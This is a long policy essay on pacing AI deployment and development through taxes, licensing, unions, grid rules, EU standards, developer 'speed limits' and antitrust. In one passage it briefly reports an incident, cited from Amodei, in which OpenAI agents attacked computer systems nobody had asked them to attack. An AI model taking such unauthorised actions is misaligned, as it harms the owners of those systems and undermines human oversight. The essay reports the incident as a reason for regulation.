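Lehr and Restrepo's tax is worthwhile because a dollar matters more to someone whose income has fallen. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that a tax can make sense even for a government that doesn't care about equality. Displaced workers expect their income to recover, so they want to borrow, but banks won't lend to them. A firm that automates compares its costs and savings at the market interest rate, without considering that it is lowering workers' incomes just when they most need the money.

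Their best tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over ten years and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway to completion instead of 16. Workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, other workers lose 0.19 percent, and people who enter the workforce later lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain is 0.20 percent.

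These gains are small and depend heavily on the details of the model. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) put the overall gain at 4 percent, twenty times as much. Both versions support slowing automation, but neither gives a reliable estimate of the gain.

### Would it be cheaper to pay the workers?

A government that can find the people who lose from automation and pay them directly has no reason to slow it. Lehr and Restrepo agree that such payments would be the better policy, but they argue for the tax because governments are bad at targeting. The United States has a program for workers displaced by foreign trade, but other researchers found that its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of income that trade competition cost workers. General welfare programs reach more people, but they also pay many whose incomes fell for other reasons and can weaken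 the incentive to work.

Beraja and Zorzi estimate that a government would have to give the average automated worker about $20,000 to match the benefit of their tax. They note that the total would far exceed the trade program's budget, but this shows only that the program is small. A fairer test of whether delay costs less would compare the payments, plus the harm done by the taxes that fund them, with the output lost by automating more slowly.

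The historical cases suggest that it is easiest to target help to displaced workers when one employer makes the change on a known date. Bell knew which operators worked at each exchange. The railroads paid about $36 million in separation benefits while removing about 18,000 firemen's posts, or about $2,000 a post. The union agreements on mergers and cargo handling specified who qualified for payments and how much they would receive.

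A severance payment helps less when the harm comes through wages. Between 1985 and 2007, incomes grew 16 percent less for American workers who began the period in routine jobs than for similar workers. Some lost their jobs, but others kept working for lower pay, and no employer had dismissed them or owed them anything.

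## How does AI differ from dial exchanges, diesels and cash machines?

Most of the obstacles that slowed the earlier machines are weaker for AI, and some don't exist. Customers have almost nothing to install, the price is falling very fast, and no company has a territory to itself. But firms still have to reorganize work around AI, as Bell did around dial exchanges, and researchers disagree about how long that will take.

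### One plant for every customer

Bell had to put a switch in every exchange, and banks had to buy and install cash machines one at a time. An AI developer improves a model once, and every customer who uses it over the internet can have the new version the same day.

AI does need physical plant, but it is concentrated in a small number of very large data centers. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so the plant limits how much AI the world can use, but it has less effect on who can use it. A village telephone exchange needed a whole switch for a few calls a night, while a firm with four employees can rent a tiny share of the same data center that serves a large bank.

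Large firms still use AI more than small ones. In the Census Bureau's survey of businesses up to early October 2026, about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent in every size group below 50 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). This doesn't necessarily mean that AI pays off better in large firms, because a large firm is more likely to have at least one use to report. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), which makes this point, also reports that young firms, which tend to be small, are active users. These firms resemble the independent telephone companies, which had no switchboards to scrap.

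### How fast the price is falling

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

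The small telephone exchange in the adoption test turned down a machine that cost $10,000 a year and saved $4,000. If the machine's cost had fallen 13-fold a year, it would have been worth buying after a little more than four months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate for AI, five- to tenfold a year. Even at fivefold, the exchange would have waited about seven months.

The decline slows as a capability ages. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but less than five-fold a year two years later. In a comment on their article, the economist Nils Lehr, who developed the automation tax model with Restrepo, asked whether investor subsidies explain part of the fall, since AI companies lose money. Subsidies would exaggerate the trend only if they covered a growing share of the cost. If customers always pay half the true cost, price and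 cost fall equally fast.

A more serious limit is that AI fees are only part of what a firm pays for. Suppose a job costs $10 in AI fees and $10 for an employee to check the result. After a 13-fold fall, the fees are 77 cents, but the job still costs $10.77, more than half of what it did before. Further cuts in AI fees can save at most another 77 cents.

### How many people use it?

The Census Bureau's survey found that 3.7 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10 percent did two years later (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the rate jumped to 17.3 percent. By early October 2026 it was 24.6 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Adoption has run slightly ahead of what firms expected, since only 20 to 23 percent of those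 surveyed between December and May expected to be using AI six months later (Census Bureau 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*).

Other measures produce very different figures. The worker figures in the table come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, except the weekly one, which comes from a study involving the polling company Gallup, cited in Chalfant's *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026). The payment figure comes from Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026*.

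| What is counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Businesses in the payment company Ramp's records that paid for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | August 2026 | 40.5% |
| Employees who use AI at least weekly | published October 2026 | 28% |
| Working hours spent using generative AI | August 2026 | 5.3% |
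| Working hours saved by generative AI | August 2026 | 2.1% |

The Ramp figure covers only businesses in Ramp's own records, which may not be typical, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes it as a share of all businesses. The Census figure is low partly because it counts every firm equally. According to Allen, 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the largest 1 percent or so employ more than half of all workers. In the winter of 2025–26, 18 percent of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

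The Harvard tracker estimates that generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. Bell took all of the 1920s to raise the share of its telephones with dials from 2 to 32 percent. But a dial telephone replaced the operator on nearly every local call, whereas a worker counts as an AI user after getting help with one email. AI use takes up 5.3 percent of hours, or about two hours of a 40-hour week, and saves about 50 minutes.

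It isn't clear that AI use at work is still growing. The tracker's share of workers using AI fell from 45.2 percent in May to 40.5 percent in August, and the share of hours fell from 6.3 to 5.3 percent. The May figures are from Nordqvist (2026), *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*. Meanwhile, the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week, for any purpose, rose from 8 percent in March to 19 percent in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). The surveys cover different people and use different questions. Summer holidays may have lowered the tracker's August figure, and the Census rate for firms kept rising.

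### Does AI meet the obstacle that held up Bell?

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies. A review in the online law journal Jotwell uses law firms to illustrate the three stages they describe. Developers invent a better language model, someone turns it into a legal research tool, and law firms adopt the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow because people and organizations change slowly, however good the model is.

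In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They give medicine as an example of a bottleneck, because AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

AI in most offices is so far closer to the improved manual switchboard of the early 1900s, which let each operator handle more calls, than to the dial exchange, which replaced operators. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of firms that have adopted AI use it in three or fewer business functions. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how much they collaborate.

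One argument against comparing AI to these earlier machines is that AI can do more of a worker's job. Bell's switch could take over only one part of the operator's job. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, can read the same documents and use the same software as a human worker. A firm can therefore give it one task without redesigning the others, which lowers the cost of mixing people and machines that is central to Feigenbaum and Gross's model.

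Agents can also do some of the reorganizing. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui 2026), 32 percent of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying a software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Forty percent of respondents at large organizations were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the figure at smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent. This widening gap suggests that installing AI has not become easy, because smaller organizations should otherwise be catching up.

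AI agents can now work for days. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A human intervened only once, after the agent forgot where it had stored some login details. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to carry out a research project, and the agents did all the engineering without help.

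But a model that can finish a task can't necessarily replace an employee. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its capability index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met its standard for an employee. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, reports that Narayanan would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. On these tests, AI has come closer to being such an assistant but hasn't clearly become one.

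Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that a gradual start would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. This seems right, and it weakens the historical comparison. Better switches did not help Bell print directories or train subscribers, so the cost of reorganizing stayed high. If better AI models lower that cost, AI could spread slowly for some years and then much faster. This is most likely in digital work that a firm can change by itself, and much less likely where the change needs someone else's consent, such as a drug regulator's.

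### Competition instead of exclusive territories

A firm that finds one AI developer too slow can buy from another, whereas a household in Bell's territory that wanted a dial telephone in 1930 had to wait for Bell.

Building the strongest models takes so much money that few companies compete. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, it would spend more on computing in a year than a one-gigawatt data center costs up front.

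Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, limit the power of these few companies. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the strongest models by a year or less. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models are less of a threat to the leading developers than they appear, because the leaders' own prices are falling quickly. Those falling prices may protect the leaders' business, but firms get cheap access to last year's best capabilities whether they buy from the leaders or use open models, so the choice hardly affects the pace of automation. If the leading developers agreed to withhold a new capability, customers could probably find it elsewhere within a year or so, though the wait might be longer if open developers rely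 on learning from the leaders' models.

Competition between countries adds to the pressure. A British subscriber in 1930 who found the Post Office slow could not switch to Bell. But AI models can cross borders, and many Chinese developers publish theirs, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A country that slowed its own developers would not stop its firms from using foreign models.

China and the United States are far from equal in data centers and chips, though. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. Stewart also reports that China's chip supply is more exposed to disruption than America's, and that trade data suggest $3 billion of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia. A downloaded model still needs chips to run, so a shortage limits how widely a country can use it.

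### Fewer places to move

When Bell converted a city to dial, most of the young women who would otherwise have become operators were hired by offices and restaurants, whose jobs dial didn't threaten. AI is spreading through many kinds of work at once, and office work is among the most exposed. In November 2025, 63 percent of workers in finance and 62 percent in professional services used generative AI, according to Allen. Use was lower in manufacturing but growing faster. A bank clerk who loses a job to AI may therefore find that accounting firms need fewer clerks too.

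So far, firms report very little effect on jobs. The Census Bureau has asked twice how AI changed a business's total employment over the previous six months, and Tabarrok compares the answers:

| Effect of AI on employment | December 2023–February 2024 | November 2025–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased it | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased it | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These figures are probably shares of the firms that use AI, since only about 5 percent of all firms used it in the first round. The answers were similar for large and small firms. Information businesses reported the most change.

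In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Both changes are small compared with the fall in the number of American bank tellers, which has been about 3 percent a year since 2010.

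These surveys are the best available evidence on what had happened by early 2026, but a poor guide to what comes next. They ended before most of the year's growth in use. They also count firms rather than jobs, so large cuts at a few firms would barely show. Averages can also hide losses concentrated in one group, as they did with Bell's older operators. Small early losses don't rule out large ones later, since teller jobs held roughly steady for decades before they fell sharply.

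### A machine that helps to build the next one

Unlike dial exchanges, which did not help Bell's engineers design better ones, AI models write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. AI agents have also beaten human experts at parts of AI research where a computer can score the result, such as making small language models train faster.

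Kirgis and colleagues tested the parts that a computer can't score. They took the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent, along with $3,000 of AI use, computing time for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both, scoring them 1 and 2 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas but tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both stopped with more than half their budget unspent. A second run with a different model failed in nearly all the same ways.

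The result is useful but narrow. The test covered two papers, the graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and no human team tried the same questions in six days. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped run the test, had already argued that AI would spread slowly. The scores were low enough that bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections, but developers have since released stronger models. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously enough to plan regular repeats of the test.

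An AI agent that does the engineering lets researchers try more ideas, even if it lacks good research judgment. This makes the pace of AI harder to control than that of dial service. The speed of AI's improvement depends on its use, unlike in Lehr and Restrepo's tax model, and use by a handful of developers may matter more than use by everyone else. Using AI to develop AI also makes development harder to distinguish from deployment. A company that puts its newest model to work on AI research has deployed it, though no customer has bought it, and a rule that covered only sales to customers would not apply.

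## Which levers could pace AI deployment, and who holds them?

Most proposals to slow AI that reached Washington in 2026 would slow the development of new models but leave firms free to deploy existing ones as quickly as they like. The power to pace deployment lies with state legislatures, sector regulators, unions and the European Union, most of which hold it for other purposes.

| Lever | Who holds it | What it mainly affects |
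|---|---|---|
| Power connections, electricity prices and land use | Utility regulators, grid operators, local voters | The supply of computing, for building and using AI alike |
| Licensing and sector rules | Legislatures and the regulators of medicine, transport and banking | Use in that sector |
| Union contracts | Unions and the employers that bargain with them | Use at those employers |
| Technical standards and audits | Standards bodies and the governments that rely on them | Sale and use of systems the law treats as risky |
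| Rules on developers | Congress, the states and the developers themselves | Building and releasing new models |
| Competition law | Courts and antitrust agencies | Agreements between developers |
| Taxes | Legislatures | Use, through its cost |

### Power lines and town votes

A law firm doesn't need a utility commission's approval to start using AI, because it installs no utility equipment. But commissions can affect the supply of computing by deciding how soon a data center gets power and what it pays. A California commission once ordered a telephone company to automate faster. Today's regulators mostly want to keep the grid reliable and decide who pays for new equipment, rather than set a pace for AI.

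In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power transmission, told regional grid operators to fix their rules for connecting very large customers. One commissioner warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). The order stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026).

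PJM, a grid operator serving 13 states and Washington, DC, then proposed sometimes cutting power to large customers that hadn't brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed reviewing requests from large customers and new power plants together in a one-year process (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

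States have mostly focused on price and commitment. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* describes a growing number of special tariffs for large customers. Texas proposed a non-refundable connection fee in March 2026, but in September its utility commission dropped the fee and extended the deadlines for new sites, according to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026).

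Electricity prices alone are a weak lever for pacing AI deployment. By Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt data center costs $7.6 billion a year in up-front spending spread over five years, plus $0.9 billion a year to run. A tariff that doubled every running cost, including electricity, would raise the total by about 11 percent, and a few weeks of falling AI costs would cancel that increase. A long wait for a grid connection matters more, because a data center can't operate without power.

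Local voters can block data center construction. On November 3, 2026, they favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures against data centers, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 measures supporting them. Nine of the 40 results are not legally binding because the measures only expressed support or opposition.

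Offices in a town that bans a data center can still use AI models running in another state. Local votes against data centers would slow AI only if so many places refused them that developers ran short of sites with power. The votes might also lose support if developers addressed voters' complaints. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among those complaints, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution.

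A shortage of computing also raises its price for everyone, whatever they use it for, and the leading developers can probably outbid a hospital or a school. Ordinary use might therefore slow before the development of new models does.

### Work that the law reserves for people

Laws that reserve a task for a licensed person resemble railroad full-crew laws. They directly limit AI deployment, and legislatures and sector regulators can apply them to one task at a time.

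Medicine has the most examples. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a licensed physician or other qualified professional make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy. In January 2026, Utah instead began a trial in which an AI system renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

A rule that requires a human signature may do little to slow automation. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A five-minute check by a professional who costs $120 an hour adds $10 to each decision, however cheap the AI becomes. A 1.2-second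 check adds four cents. The rule therefore slows automation only if it also specifies what the person must do or holds that person responsible for mistakes.

The dispute over driverless trucks resembles the one over the diesel fireman. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Federal law has also capped exemptions from vehicle safety standards at 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. The cap affects cars built without a steering wheel, but not driverless taxis that keep the ordinary controls.

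Airliners in the United States must have at least two pilots. Jets also carried a flight engineer until manufacturers automated much of the job and a presidential task force accepted two-person cockpits in 1981. Manufacturers have since proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that nobody had shown this to be as safe as having two. Regulators can hold that position because airlines need a certificate to fly and passengers and pilots support caution.

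Banking law rarely requires a human to make the decision. American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, which discourages them from using models they can't explain. The European Union's data protection law goes further and gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

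Licensing rules can pace AI well where work needs a license and the customer can't easily go elsewhere. They do much less in marketing, software or general office work, where no license exists.

### What unions have won since 2023

Dockworkers still have the leverage that won the Pacific longshoremen their 1960 deal. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts for three days. Its six-year contract, which members ratified in February 2025, raised pay by 62 percent and kept a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment.

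The ban covers machines that work with no human involvement. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment if they settle staffing with the union. The ban's reach therefore depends largely on what counts as human involvement. In June 2024 the union had broken off talks over an automatic gate in Mobile, Alabama, that handled trucks without its members. The contract expires in September 2030. On the Pacific coast, a 2008 contract gave employers the right to automate terminals, and several have done so.

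Screen actors struck for 118 days in 2023. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness:

| Use of AI | What the 2023 contract required |
|---|---|
| A replica made with the performer's participation | Consent to a reasonably specific description of the use, and pay for the days the performer would have worked |
| A replica of a background actor | Consent, and no use of replicas to meet the minimum number of background actors |
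| A synthetic performer who resembles no particular actor | Notice to the union and bargaining over payment if it replaces a human performer |

The contract still let studios use synthetic performers after bargaining. It also exempted some uses, such as satire, from the consent requirement. The same year, film and television writers won a rule that studios could not treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it, though a writer could choose to use it with the company's consent. The actors' contract ran until the end of June 2026 and the writers' until May 1, so each limit comes up again in every round of bargaining.

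Some unions have accepted job losses in exchange for severance pay. In 2023, Las Vegas casino workers won contracts that pay them $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their jobs. A worker with ten years' service would receive $20,000, the amount Beraja and Zorzi estimate it would take to match their automation tax. Like other severance, this does not help workers who keep their jobs at lower pay.

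About 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and the share is much lower in finance and professional services, where AI use is highest. An employer without a union can usually introduce AI without bargaining with anyone. Union contracts can also backfire if customers can buy the same service from a company that hasn't signed one. Some employers can also move the work abroad, as film studios sometimes do, though ports can't.

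### Europe's late standards

Unlike Congress with automatic couplers, the European Union set its deadlines for AI before the standards existed.

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, regulates "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, lending and education. Their developers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. An employer that uses one must assign competent people to oversee it and tell workers before putting it into use.

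The Act relies on technical standards to spell out these duties. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to meet them, which is called a presumption of conformity. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft did not go out for public comment until that October.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until the standards were ready, with a final date in case they never were. In 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to use fixed dates instead:

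| System | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products such as machinery and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The late standards therefore gave companies 12 to 16 more months without these duties. That probably sped up deployment a little, although some cautious buyers may have waited to see what the law would require. Late standards can also slow deployment. If the EU had kept the original dates, firms without a standard to follow might have held back useful systems, much as American railroads threatened to stop carrying passengers when the deadline for positive train control approached.

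The Act lets most developers of high-risk systems assess those systems themselves. New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows the risk of leaving too much to companies. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use these tools to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so some of those without audits may have been complying. An audit rule needs a clear test of who must comply and someone outside the company to apply it.

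### A speed limit on building the next model

The historical cases offer no close precedent for pacing AI development, since nobody tried to stop Bell's engineers from designing better switches. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, slowing the invention of a technology is an inefficient way to protect workers. But the model leaves out accidents and loss of control, the main reasons people in the industry give for slowing down.

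In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing the development of frontier AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he cited an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace among companies in democracies, and then seeking agreement with other governments.

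Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version itself.

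How much a wait slows a company depends on how much the new model helps. Suppose the next model would take 180 days to build with the old model's help alone. During the wait, work continues at that speed, and afterward the new model makes it faster:

*days to the next model = wait + (180 − wait) ÷ speed-up*

| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
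| 1.5 times | 120 | 125 | 140 | 150 |
| 3 times | 60 | 69 | 100 | 120 |
| 10 times | 18 | 31 | 72 | 99 |

If the new model makes research 50% faster, Anthropic's voluntary wait delays development by about five days and a 90-day wait delays it by a month. If the model makes research ten times as fast, the 90-day wait makes development take more than five times as long. The rule would slow development only a little at first, but much more if AI took over most of the research.

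Someone would also have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. A company could release a series of small improvements and argue that none of them triggered the wait. Railroads and the firemen's union spent years in court over what counted as a new train, and a model's abilities are harder to define than a train's route.

The wait also reduces any lead over foreign competitors. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, according to Parekh. A company that builds three models a year and loses 30 days on each would lose 90 days a year, a quarter to a half of that lead, if Chinese developers did not slow down too. Amodei opposes a pause partly for this reason and wants tighter controls on exports to China alongside the American rules.

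Anthropic's earlier proposal, a confidential bill it had been circulating in Congress, was weaker. Politico published the bill in October 2026. The table's October column is based on The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), and the November column is based on a second post by Parekh.

| | October bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who would test models | Evaluators who need no license | Government agencies or third parties they license |
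| When the government could block a model | After showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk | Through a defined administrative process, before release or during training |
| State laws | Federal law would override some | States could go further in most areas |

Safety advocates had called the October bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough." The difference over blocking matters most, because delay burdens a regulator that must go to court, but burdens the developer when the developer needs an agency's approval. The crew-size rule requires the largest railroads to prove that a one-person train is safe before they run it. The November principles would move AI closer to that arrangement.

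The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI that greatly exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the ban would cover existing systems. If so, the Act would stop some deployment as well as development. It has not become law, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

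Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that even a Congress eager to regulate must write a bill that can survive a veto by an administration that prefers light rules. States can pass their own laws without the president's approval. California passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans, and New York has a similar one.

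Companies can restrain themselves without a law. Parekh reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. The pause in releases slows deployment most directly, since the other steps affect research. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic can end them when it likes.

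### Are the developers protecting themselves?

Critics say the leading companies want rules that would keep competitors out. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

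The charge deserves attention because incumbents have used regulation this way before, as the barge companies did against Southern Railway. Testing and evaluation have large fixed costs. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 10 percent for one with $500 million.

Amodei replies that his rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small companies. That helps, but a threshold can still deter a newcomer about to reach it. He also points to the revenue and commercial lead that Anthropic has given up for safety. This shows that the company will accept some losses, but a leading company might accept small losses to impose larger ones on its rivals.

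The charge is weaker against capability limits than against licensing requirements or rules that would restrict open-weight models. A rule that stops the most capable models from advancing until their safeguards catch up falls first on the leaders and gives others time to close the gap. The 1,171 employees who signed the July statement came from competing companies, so a plan to favor one company is unlikely, though all the companies could gain from keeping out newcomers.

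The motives of a rule's supporters don't show whether the rule is needed. The Pacific longshoremen had a financial interest in their safety rules, but some cargo handling was dangerous. Rules are better protected against regulatory capture when someone outside the industry writes and enforces them, and when their costs rise with a company's size.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Banks faced a similar antitrust problem when they wanted to share cash machines, and many states passed laws to allow this. AI developers, however, want permission to slow a technology rather than spread one.

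Amodei's September essay acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult without government support. He asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. The heads of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also responded favorably the same day.

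Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal pact that lowered the value of the subscriptions. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The hardest thing to prove will probably be that the leaders agreed to act, because they could all publicly support the same idea without such an agreement. The subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

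Even a sincere concern for safety may not justify an agreement between competitors. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that antitrust law does not allow the defense that competition itself is harmful.

Officials have shown little interest in giving AI companies an antitrust exemption. The companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad one, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust shield (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern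 the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Those two requests can be consistent, since a company that thinks a law is years away might want permission to act in the meantime. But it may not need an exemption for that. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a special exemption but welcomed guidance, such as a Justice Department letter reviewing a specific plan in advance. One warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications." Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

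AI developers face much less antitrust risk when they share test results or methods for monitoring agents than when they agree on a release date. The simplest legal route to an actual slowdown is a government rule, because companies that obey a law don't need to agree with one another. Unions have a broad antitrust exemption for bargaining, so dockworkers can lawfully act together to limit automation in a way that AI developers can't.

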